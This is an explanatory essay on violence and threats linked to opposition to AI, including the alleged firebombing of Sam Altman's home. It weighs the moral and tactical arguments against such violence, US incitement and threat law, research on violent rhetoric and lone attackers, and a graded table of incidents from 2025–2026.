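Such violence would probably have bad effects. *You Can't Trust Violence*, an essay by an AI-safety advocate who had warned companies about Sam Kirchner, argues that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Terrorism could also lead governments to treat AI as a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The essay points out that a few arsons and similar acts were enough to bring the word "ecoterrorist"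 into use, although the vast majority of environmentalists are peaceful.

Some critics used the April attack against everyone who warns of AI extinction. RealClearMarkets wrote that "AI doomers" had "begun visiting violence" on technology companies. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* also blamed "every politician who cited extinction risk to justify a regulatory land grab", using an attack meant to stop AI as an argument against regulating it. RealClearMarkets also called the attack "surely futile", so even a harsh critic of the movement rejected the second premise, that violence would work.

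Research on whether violence backfires is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Chenoweth's work on the success of nonviolent movements, which Stop AI cites, mostly concerns campaigns for independence or a change of regime, and *You Can't Trust Violence* admits that this work is hard to apply to a narrower policy goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarised a 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. Violent protest lowered support very slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

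These experiments measured people's opinions after they read an article, which is only indirect evidence of whether a law would pass. They suggest that violent protest fails to win the support a peaceful protest could have won, even if it does not turn many people against the cause. That is a serious loss for campaigners who need to persuade legislators and foreign governments.

High stakes do not support the second premise, because they also make mistakes more harmful. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* addresses readers who already expect disaster and points out that raising the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophic loss. Someone who thinks everything depends on a treaty therefore has more reason than anyone else to avoid acts that might wreck it. Yudkowsky made a related point that killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however certain the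 diagnosis.

### Would preventing extinction make it right?

Even if an attack would reduce the danger, most moral traditions hold that people do not lose their right not to be killed just because others would benefit. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to provide organs for five dying patients, even though more people would survive.

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, find that rule harder to explain. According to Garry's List, Moreno-Gama called himself one in a memoir for a community college English class, writing that he gave "very little credence to intentions if the results do not match". The website compared his choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But the bystander knows what each choice will do and has no time to try anything else,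 while someone planning to attack Altman's home could not know what it would achieve and had time to try other things.

Many philosophers would allow someone to override the right not to be killed to prevent a large enough disaster, and extinction would be the largest possible. People may also kill in self-defence, and Garry's List argued that the extinction argument could make the firebombing look like "rational self-defense". In both cases, the force must be necessary and have a real prospect of stopping the harm, and self-defence normally requires an immediate threat as well. A chief executive at home at night is not an immediate threat to anyone's life, and there were lawful ways to oppose his company. The fire would not have stopped OpenAI's work, so the attack would fail these tests even if Altman had no special claim to protection. It also allegedly endangered a security guard, who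 was not building AI.

Estimates of the chance of extinction also vary enormously, so if one person can decide that the exception applies, an attacker who acts on the highest figure overrules everyone who disagrees, including most experts. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", that people are especially prone to convince themselves that breaking a moral rule will serve the common good. On his view, someone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their reasoning before they doubt the rule.

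*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that believing an apocalypse is near can make people more tolerant of risk and more willing to take extreme action. The Islamic State justified its brutality by claiming that the world was ending and ordinary ethical rules no longer applied. People who commit atrocities often feel that their emergency is different from others, so that feeling is poor evidence that it really is different.

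The third premise would also justify violence against the campaigners. Mowshowitz noted that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against people who oppose AI, reasoning that AI could cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. If a sincere belief about future deaths is enough to justify an attack, each side would be justified in attacking the other. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a rule on violence that does not depend on who is right about AI.

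### Private violence and lawful force

Yudkowsky supports using force to stop AI if governments use it to enforce a law. He argues that a well-run state's violence is "predictable and avoidable" because it comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot, but they can't learn the rules of every stranger who might throw a firebomb. In 2023 he gave the example of a city councillor who enforces restrictions on new housing. He thinks such restrictions are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but that it would still be wrong to shoot the councillor.

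Critics dispute how much it matters whether force is lawful. One reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2023 article, objected that a person shot by the police is "no less dead" and that some of the worst killings in history were legal. Another pointed out that governments can be capricious too, and that the English Parliament had a better claim than Charles I to be upholding the law when it fought him. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He wrote that lawful force can be unjust and that one can "make a case for" John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave uprising.

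His distinction is therefore a strong presumption with exceptions. But the people Brown wanted to free could not vote, go to court or leave. Americans who fear AI can do all three, and can publish books about it, so no exception of that kind comes close to applying to them.

#### What the TIME article proposed

Yudkowsky's much-quoted sentence about airstrikes comes from his March 2023 article in TIME, in which he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every specialised AI chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as methods improved. He meant the threat of airstrikes to cover even countries that had never joined the agreement, and thought allied countries should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training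 runs.

Critics understandably quote this, because he was prepared to see people killed, and to risk a nuclear war, to prevent extinction, which looks very much like the third premise. An X user told him that his views "justify violence of any kind".

Some of the criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky rests on a misreading of his article in Time. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that continued their AI research. In a note two days after his article was published, he explained that he meant the risk of another country retaliating with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike, and that he opposed using them first. The wording of his article supports this explanation. However, he had once spoken off the cuff about a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons, a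 remark he later withdrew and apologised for.

Yudkowsky's proposal to strike countries that never signed the treaty is harder to defend as lawful. Treaties normally bind only the countries that join them, and he conceded that such a threat would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A commenter on a reposted copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* replied that the bombing had broken international law, and the UN Security Council had condemned it. The Security Council could authorise force against a country that endangered everyone, but without its approval an airstrike would be hard to distinguish from an illegal act of war. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares also proposes that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres.

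Someone could reasonably reject the plan as reckless, but it does not justify an attack by an individual. Under it, governments would announce the rule in advance, apply it everywhere and give the other country a chance to comply. A worldwide ban might also stop the development of dangerous AI, whereas a fire at one executive's house could not.

### What if politics fails?

The critics' best reply concerns people who no longer believe a ban is possible. Dossier accepts that the movement's condemnations seem sincere but argues that its ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". It asks what campaigners will do "if democracy proves too slow" and the companies carry on. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?"

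Moreno-Gama's remark about first exhausting peaceful means suggests that the worry is realistic. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and that "I expect that we all die". He models success on the international system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but as another reader noted, governments built that system after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI treaty also requires a disaster first, and MIRI is right that the first disaster could kill everyone, people who believe MIRI have good reason to despair.

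Part of the tactical argument against violence would hold even if Congress rejected every bill on AI, because companies could still replace their executives and other countries would still have data centres. Soares wrote, in a post Mowshowitz quoted, that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." But telling someone that violence probably won't work may not be enough to dissuade them if they think everyone is about to die. They may decide that even a tiny chance is worth taking, particularly if there is no longer any prospect of a treaty for violence to endanger.

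The moral objection does not have this weakness. Altman's right not to be attacked in his home does not depend on whether a bill passes, and a stranger's certainty about AI is no more reliable after a lost vote. Dossier claims that no prominent figure has answered its question, but Mowshowitz did so in the opening lines of his essay, ruling out political violence with "No exceptions." If lawful campaigning fails, campaigners should keep trying and accept that they may lose. This is hard to ask of someone who expects to lose everything, but a moral limit must also apply to people who are losing.

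The American anti-abortion movement shows that many people can accept such a limit. Its members commonly believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of children a year in the United States. The second premise is also stronger in their case than in that of AI's opponents. Yudkowsky observed that banning abortion in one state can prevent some abortions there, while shutting down AI in one place achieves almost nothing, and the same difference applies to violence. The country's main anti-abortion organisations still condemned an anti-abortion extremist's murder of the doctor George Tiller in 2009, although his clinic in Wichita, Kansas, closed for good afterwards.

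Violence also hurt the anti-abortion movement's peaceful members. In 1994, the year after another doctor was murdered, Congress made it a federal crime to block a clinic's entrance, a tactic nonviolent protesters had used for years. The movement won its greatest victory in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion after decades of elections, lawsuits and judicial appointments.

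Critics of the AI-safety movement fear that some people who believe AI will cause extinction will conclude that violence is justified. A few opponents of abortion did reach that conclusion about their own cause. Paul Hill, a former minister, argued publicly that killing abortion doctors was a justified defence of unborn children, and in 1994 he shot dead a doctor and the man escorting him in Florida. Millions of Americans shared his belief that abortion killed unborn children, but very few agreed that it entitled them to kill.

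## What law and research say about speech and violence

American law protects much speech in favour of violence, including Paul Hill's arguments before he killed anyone. Under the First Amendment, the government generally can't punish speech unless it falls into one of a few narrow categories. Two of them are relevant to what people said about AI before and after the attack on Altman's home: incitement, which is aimed at people who might commit a crime, and threats, which are aimed at the victim.

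### Incitement

The current test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally at a farm. The film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said in a speech that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law punished "mere advocacy".

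Under the Brandenburg test, a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), an anti-war protester said, as police cleared a road, that the crowd would take the street later. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him because "later" was too indefinite to count as imminent.

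The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) was closer to the April dispute in its facts. Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants, and a few people had used violence against people who kept shopping there. Charles Evers, an NAACP official who led the boycott, had talked in speeches about breaking the necks of people who ignored it. A Mississippi judge held Evers, the NAACP and more than a hundred others liable for about $1.25 million.

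The Supreme Court threw out the judgment. It accepted that Evers's audience might have thought he was inviting violence. But with one possible exception, the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after his speech that April, and the Mississippi judge had found no violence after his speeches in 1969. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that advocates must be free to make "spontaneous and emotional appeals", but that the case would have been harder if violence had followed the strong language.

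The ruling also covers people who belong to the same movement as an attacker. The Mississippi judge had blamed the NAACP partly because it never repudiated Evers. The Supreme Court said that people have no legal duty to repudiate another person's acts unless they would otherwise be liable for them, and that belonging to a group is not enough to make them liable. Sharing a chat server with Moreno-Gama therefore did not by itself legally oblige PauseAI to condemn the firebombing, though the group had moral and political reasons to do so.

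### Threats

A threat can be a crime even if the speaker never means to carry it out, because the fear it causes is itself a harm. The threatened violence does not have to be imminent either. The difficult legal question has been what the speaker must know to be guilty.

In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to the singer Coles Whalen, a stranger. Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The justices threw out his stalking conviction 7–2, Howe reported in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. To convict someone for a threat, prosecutors now have to show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see the words as threatening violence, according to Middle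 Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Counterman v. Colorado*.

Justice Elena Kagan's reason was that people afraid of making an honest mistake may also hold back lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect (summarised in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*). She also explained that incitement requires intent, not just recklessness, because it is often very close to ordinary political protest.

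### Three statements about AI

"AI will probably kill everyone" is a forecast, with no call to action and no threat by the speaker to hurt anyone. The First Amendment protects it whether it is right or wrong, even if the speaker foresees that some listener might react violently, because foreseeing a reaction is different from intending it.

Only a very unusual setting could change this. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An American court would still ask whether the speaker meant to incite the mob.

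"It is time to act" is more open to interpretation, but the law also protects it in almost every case. Moreno-Gama posted nearly these words on PauseAI's server in December 2025. He named no crime or target, and the attack came four months later, so the message falls far short of the imminence required for speech to lose protection. The same words could lose protection if someone said them outside an executive's home to people holding lit firebombs, because everyone there would know what "act" meant.

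A call to kill listed people is the only one of the three that could easily lose protection, though not automatically. In an essay that strangers read at home over several months, it may not be incitement, because no violence is imminent. Prosecutors would have a better case if the writer sent it to someone who was armed, willing and near a target. They could also charge solicitation, which means asking another person to commit a particular crime with the intent that they do it. Solicitation does not require the crime to be imminent.

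People named on a published list could treat it as a threat. In 2002, a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld a verdict against anti-abortion activists over "wanted"-style posters and a website that listed abortion doctors and struck out the names of those who had been murdered. The activists had not explicitly threatened anyone, but killings had followed earlier posters, and the court ruled 6–5 that the doctors could reasonably take the new ones as threats. Including names and addresses makes this kind of case much stronger, because readers need them to find a victim and can follow an argument without them.

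Moreno-Gama's document allegedly contained such a list. Whether the list was also in the version he apparently emailed to his former college would matter in any prosecution over that email. The attempted murder charges do not depend on this. *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) established that prosecutors may use a defendant's protected speech as evidence of motive or intent.

### Experiments on violent language

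The law deliberately protects some speech that may increase violence, so speech can be legal and still have had an effect. Researchers have tried to measure that effect, mostly by asking people whether they approve of violence, because trying to provoke real attacks would be unethical.

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three experiments before the 2010 US midterm elections, two with nationally representative samples and one with 384 college students. He randomly gave each person one of two versions of the same political message. In the plain version, a politician promised to "work hard to get our economy back on track", Kalmoe recalled in Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. The other version used mild violent metaphors, such as politicians "fighting" for things. He then asked participants about violence against leaders and the government.

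The metaphors increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. In the second national study, they had no significant effect on anyone else. Researchers who test many subgroups can find an effect in one of them by chance, but Kalmoe found a similar pattern more than once, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

His result somewhat supports the worry that rhetoric affects a small, susceptible group more than the public as a whole. But he measured only what people said just after reading a short text, not whether the effect lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

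It is even less certain that the result applies to warnings about AI. Kalmoe changed the style of a message and kept its content the same, but the extinction warning alarms people because of its content. Political messages also usually have an opponent, whom the listener may already dislike. A warning that a technology is dangerous need not have a human enemy. When a speaker adds one, as Moreno-Gama did in his essay, the warning becomes more like the partisan speech researchers have studied.

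A better experiment would give people different versions of the same forecast about AI, some blaming named executives or saying that peaceful methods had failed, and then ask them about specific violent acts. The results could show whether campaigners should change their wording, but not whether their forecast is true.

Reactions to violence may matter as well as warnings before it. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai found that Luigi Mangione's arrest for the killing of Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive, increased support for partisan violence among Democrats, according to PsyPost's *The folk hero narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence*. Moreno-Gama had remarked on how many people excused Mangione. Public praise for an attacker endorses violence more directly than a forecast about AI does, so this finding applies more to people who celebrate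 attacks than to people who predict disaster.

### How many people support political violence?

Surveys have often suggested that a large minority of Americans approve of political violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) argued that much of this apparent support is measurement error. They attributed it to vague questions, in which "violence" might mean a shove or a murder, and to respondents who weren't paying attention.

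Inattention matters because of how researchers counted the answers. A common question asked how far violence was justified and offered five choices, from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted the last four as support, so someone who picks an answer at random will appear to support violence 80% of the time. In one of the team's studies, 31% of people failed a simple test of whether they had taken in what they read. If all of them answered at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would still show about 25% support (0.31 × 0.8).

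Westwood and his co-authors ran four experiments with 4,904 people that described specific crimes and offered clearer answer options. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys. Nearly all participants wanted the attackers to face criminal charges.

Kalmoe, who had helped design the earlier question, objected with Mason in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They wrote that their own book had already shown how much the answer depends on the wording, with figures from 1% to 80% (the highest was for the violence of the American Revolution). They also thought the attention test was too harsh because it asked people to remember which state an incident had happened in. Aggressive people are more likely to miss such details, they argued, and are also more likely to sincerely support violence.

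Both sides agree that no single percentage captures support for violence. Westwood and colleagues argue convincingly that the highest estimates are inflated, but a question about political parties may miss people who would make an exception for one person they hate. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* describes a study by Clifford and colleagues that asked people about a list of aggressive acts against the figure they considered most harmful to America. Only about 30% rejected every act. That wording is closer to Moreno-Gama's view of Altman than a question about Democrats and Republicans is.

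Supporting political violence is also very different from committing it. Even 2.9% of American adults would be more than seven million people, whereas Westwood and colleagues cite a count of 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019. Opinion surveys can't show how rhetoric might move people from support to action.

### What lone attackers have in common

In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. They found no single profile among them. The attacks were rarely impulsive, and the attackers regularly had some contact with a wider movement, pressure group or terrorist organisation.

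In 79% of cases other people also knew about the attacker's extremist beliefs, and in 64% family or friends knew of an intention to commit terrorism. Threat assessors use the term "leakage" when attackers reveal such beliefs or plans to others. A 2016 study by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, found leakage in only 46% of the lone attackers it examined, even though it counted both extreme views and plans. Both studies relied largely on public records, which may omit remarks to relatives, so some of the difference may come from how much each team could find out.

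Moreno-Gama fits this pattern well. He allegedly planned for weeks, had joined the forums of two movements, and told a journalist about "Luigi-ing" executives. But a study that includes only attackers can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone attackers with 2,108 ordinary people from Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The attackers were more likely to have criminal convictions, to be unemployed and to have a diagnosed mental disorder, while the ordinary people were more likely to report chronic stress and relationship problems. About 12% of the ordinary people who were asked had looked at propaganda by lone attackers, such as manifestos, and the study found no reliable difference between them and the attackers in this respect. Nearly 8% of the ordinary sample had witnessed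 someone make a direct threat of extremist violence.

No single factor predicted who would attack. The comparison between attackers and ordinary people is imperfect because the attackers' histories came from court papers and news reports, while the ordinary people described themselves. Even so, the finding suggests that Moreno-Gama's reading or his presence on a campaign's server would not have been enough to identify him as a future attacker.

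### Mental disorder among attackers

Terrorists as a whole do not seem to have unusually high rates of mental disorder. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) combined research on 73 groups of terrorists, 13,648 people in all. In the studies that reported diagnoses, 17.4% of the terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. Every study had a high risk of bias, and many relied on news and court reports, which can miss a diagnosis.

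*A False Dichotomy?*, a study by Emily Corner and Paul Gill, found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher for lone attackers than for members of terrorist groups. One likely reason is that groups turn away recruits who seem unstable. The rate may also depend on the cause. In Gill's earlier sample of 119, 52% of those with a single-issue cause, such as abortion or animal rights, had a diagnosed disorder, compared with 25% of those inspired by al-Qaeda. Opposition to AI is closer to a single-issue cause.

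These figures make the defence's account of Moreno-Gama's illness more plausible, but they can't confirm it or show that illness caused the attack. Corner and Gill also found that lone attackers with a disorder were at least as likely as those without one to stockpile weapons and train, which supports the view that someone can be ill and still plan an attack.

### "Stochastic terrorism" and "dangerous speech"

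Some critics describe the extinction warning as "stochastic terrorism". An anonymous blogger popularised the term in 2011 to mean using mass communication to stir up lone attackers, whose violence is statistically predictable although individual attacks are not.

The idea of stochastic terrorism is plausible. A leader who keeps calling an opponent a traitor who deserves to die, after several followers have already attacked people, can hardly be surprised by another attack. But the term also implies that the speaker wants the violence, or at least accepts it, and critics often infer this from the attack itself. Stochastic terrorism is not a category in American law, and much of the speech given that label would not meet the Brandenburg test for incitement because no violence is imminent.

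Susan Benesch, an American human rights lawyer, uses the term "dangerous speech" for expression that can increase the risk that an audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. Because the definition is based on risk, speech can be dangerous even if the speaker intends no harm. Benesch assesses it by looking at the message, the speaker, the audience, the medium and the social context. Typical messages compare people to vermin or claim that they are a mortal threat to the audience. She developed the idea largely from cases of mass violence between ethnic and political groups.

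Extinction warnings partly fit this description, since they tell an audience that it is in mortal danger. They fit much better when the speaker presents AI executives, rather than the technology, as the danger. PauseAI's code of conduct demands nonviolence, which counts against applying the description to that group.

The main objection to both terms is that after an attack they can fit almost any strong warning. A critic could apply them to people who say that health insurers let patients die, that abortion kills children or that oil companies are destroying the climate, since all of them blame someone for a grave harm. Altman first suspected a magazine profile. The label adds no information beyond the attack itself if the only evidence that speech was dangerous is that somebody later attacked the person it criticised.

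Benesch's approach can partly meet this objection because people can apply it before any violence occurs. They could name the features of a speech that they expect to increase the risk, then check whether violence is more common after speeches with those features. The claim that violence is "statistically predictable" needs the same kind of check, since a prediction requires a rate and something to compare it with.

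### One attacker among many readers

A single attack provides little evidence about whether the warning that AI may cause extinction leads to violence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2 million people hear the warning and one of them carries out an attack, while among similar people who never hear it, 0.25 per million attack somebody, for any cause, over the same period. Even if the warning had no effect, the 2 million listeners would carry out half an attack on average.

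| Hypothetical effect of the warning | Average number of attacks among 2 million listeners | Chance of exactly one attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 30% |
| Doubles the rate | 1 | 37% |
| Multiplies the rate by ten | 5 | 3% |

The chances in the last column assume that attackers act independently. A single attack is almost as likely if the warning has no effect as if it doubles the danger, so it gives very little reason to prefer either explanation. A single attack does count against a tenfold effect, but only because the example assumes a background rate, and nobody has a reliable figure for the real rate.

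Campaigners can't prove that their warnings are harmless by pointing to the listeners who stayed peaceful. Even if a warning doubled the rate of attacks to one in 2 million listeners, the other 1,999,999 would still attack nobody. Critics also can't conclude from one man's attack that such warnings generally cause violence.

The count leaves out what is known about the attacker. Moreno-Gama's writings are good evidence that fear of extinction shaped his choice of target. But a warning about extinction could lead someone already close to violence to target Altman without increasing the total number of attacks, though that would still matter a great deal to Altman.

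The same arithmetic limits what a forum moderator can do. If 2,000 of the listeners, including the future attacker, posted a message like "it's time to actually act", a moderator who reported all of them to the police would be wrong about 1,999.

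## Other attacks and threats linked to opposition to AI

Four days after the firebombing, Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as part of "a wave of backlash, sometimes violent and other times not", and extremism researchers have since written of an escalation. One attack cannot show whether violence against the AI industry is becoming more common, so testing these claims requires a list of cases and criteria for including them.

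The table below covers attacks and credible threats against people or property from November 2025 to early December 2026. It grades the evidence that each was motivated by opposition to AI, which is a separate question from whether a suspect is guilty. The link to AI is "established" if the attackers gave opposition to AI or data centres as a reason, for example in a note or a claim of responsibility. It is "alleged" if it rests on statements by police, prosecutors, a victim or a journalist. If nobody has published evidence of a motive, the link is "unknown" and the case does not count as anti-AI violence.

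| Date | Incident | Link to AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at an AI data centre site in Meudon, France | Established | Anarchist cell's claim of responsibility |
| 21 November 2025 | Threat to OpenAI staff, San Francisco | Alleged | Warnings about a Stop AI co-founder |
| December 2025 | Hoax emergency call about a councillor's family, Indiana | Alleged | Councillor's account |
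| January 2026 | Sabotage of power cables, Berlin | Established | Anarchist network's claim of responsibility |
| January 2026 | Threat to shoot officials or contractors, Troy, Illinois | Alleged | Arrest over a data centre dispute |
| 6 April 2026 | Shots at a councillor's home, Indianapolis | Established | Note on the doorstep |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebombing of Altman's home | Alleged | Document the FBI attributes to the accused |
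| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | Unknown | No published motive |
| 15 April 2026 | Warning at Anthropic that an executive would be killed | Unknown | No published motive |
| April 2026 | Threat against the children of Anthropic staff | Unknown | Complaint about a supposed theft |
| April 2026 | Online threats to a data centre developer, California | Alleged | Felony charge |
| May 2026 | Threats to a township treasurer, Michigan | Alleged | Treasurer's resignation speech |
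| June 2026 | Plot to kill officials at a White House event | Alleged | Data centres among several grievances |
| July 2026 | Chemicals thrown at a Microsoft data centre, Netherlands | Established | Activists' stated reasons |
| September 2026 | AI laboratory ransacked | Established | Graffiti |
| By November 2026 | Violent protest over a Microsoft data centre, Netherlands | Alleged | Protesters' demands |

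The rule excludes peaceful protest and minor disruption. For instance, activists in San Francisco stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) treats this tactic as largely symbolic.

This section also excludes attacks on technology in general. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) discusses a 26-year-old whom Italian authorities arrested in Rome on 3 April for allegedly preparing terrorist acts. The suspect was allegedly inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against technology between 1978 and 1996. Lubrano also includes anarchist attacks in Pisa and near Bourges a few days later, which the attackers justified by the links between technology, research and war. Lubrano does not report that AI was a specific motive in any of the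 three cases.

### The missing co-founder of Stop AI

OpenAI had its first serious alarm five months before the firebombing. In late 2025 Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during what Goldman described as an internal dispute. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared within days. A fellow activist, who wrote "I hope he's alive," said Kirchner had left his phone and laptop behind and his door unlocked.

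Stop AI contacted the police and OpenAI. In a public statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the group said that Kirchner might be "a danger to himself or others" and that it was "unaware of any specific threat".

On 21 November OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. According to Techdirt, the company said in an internal alert that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to get weapons. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Wired reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* that the company told staff to take off their badges when they left and not to wear its logo.

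Police later warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

The police account is more alarming than Stop AI's. Police may have known something that the group did not, or the warning may have been exaggerated as people passed it on. Kirchner has not given his side. If he did make the threat, opposition to AI is the most likely motive, given his history of protest against OpenAI, although the crisis seems to have started with a quarrel among activists. Nobody is known to have contacted the police about Moreno-Gama before 10 April.

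### Thirteen shots in Indianapolis

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council who supported a data centre that Metrobloks planned to build in his district. Officials had approved the project days earlier. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. A note in a resealable bag on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The FBI joined the local police in investigating the shooting, which ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026) called targeted.

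Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that police responded only at about 9 a.m. Accounts of the preceding eight hours differ. In his statement, Gibson said that gunfire woke them both and that he immediately ran to reassure his son. Moneywise, citing the Indianapolis Star, reported that he heard several loud bangs, left the lights off and went back to bed, then noticed the bullet holes on his way home from the gym. He may have comforted his son without realising what the noise was. Police found the door riddled with holes, so the discrepancy is no reason to doubt that the shooting happened, but the delay gave the shooter hours to get away.

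The note makes the motive unusually clear. Someone other than the shooter could have left it, or the shooter could have wanted to discredit the project's opponents, but there is no evidence of either. The FBI had made no arrest by 9 April, and extremism researchers' accounts from May and June do not mention one. Without a suspect, it is unclear whether the shooter lived nearby, belonged to a campaign or had other grievances against Gibson.

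The shooting also started an argument about rhetoric, much like the one that followed the attack on Altman's home. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that supports data centres, accused opponents of "increasingly heated and false language" and said it "has consequences", according to the energy news site Heatmap. Heatmap's reporter objected to the word "false", because data centres can harm the environment and raise the cost of living, but also saw a "powder keg forming online". A post about the shooting had gone viral in a Facebook group for opponents of data centres.

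Gibson kept supporting the project. If the shooter hoped to change his vote or his public position, the attempt failed.

### Threats against local officials

Local officials had been targeted before the Indianapolis case, which was the most violent of these incidents. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reported that Amy Drake, a county councillor elsewhere in Indiana, said someone had "swatted" her family in December 2025 while she was at a meeting about a data centre. Swatting means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. In January, police arrested a resident of Troy, Illinois, for allegedly threatening to shoot city officials or contractors over a proposed data centre.

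In April sheriff's deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly threatening a data centre developer in a Facebook group. He faced a felony charge and bail of $20,000, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. County officials called the threats explicit but did not publish them.

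On 13 May, Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where an Oracle and OpenAI data centre was under construction, resigned in tears at a public meeting. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said (404 Media, *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*). After OpenAI announced a data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, officials told The Effingham Herald about threats, but only anonymously because they feared retaliation (*Effingham Officials Report Threats After OpenAI Data Center News*). By September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described such threats as part of a national pattern.

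American local officials already received many threats before data centres became a major issue. The Bridging Divides Initiative (2025), a research project at Princeton University, recorded about 350 incidents of threats and harassment against them in the first eight months of 2025, over all kinds of disputes. Only a handful of data centre cases have reached the news, but the project searches for incidents systematically, and nobody has published a similar count for data centres alone.

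One theory predicts that such threats will grow. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), a study published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, examines AI as a source of political violence. The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, summarised two of the study's arguments. The first is that when an AI system harms someone, it is often unclear who made the decision, so the victim directs their anger elsewhere. The second is that as executives improve their security, attackers may target local officials, who have little protection and who turn an abstract technology into a physical building project.

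The shift from executives to local officials is a prediction in The Soufan Center's summary, but the Miami Herald presented it as a finding of the study. The order of events does not support the prediction well so far. The incidents in Indiana and Illinois, including the shooting at Gibson's home, all came before the firebombing, so they can't be a result of the extra security that followed it. A simpler explanation is that people who do not want a building get angry with the officials who approve it.

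### Threats against AI companies' staff

On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope marked with a senior executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to Ellis and colleagues. He left without violence and was not arrested. He may have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion. In his reported remarks, he did not mention opposition to AI.

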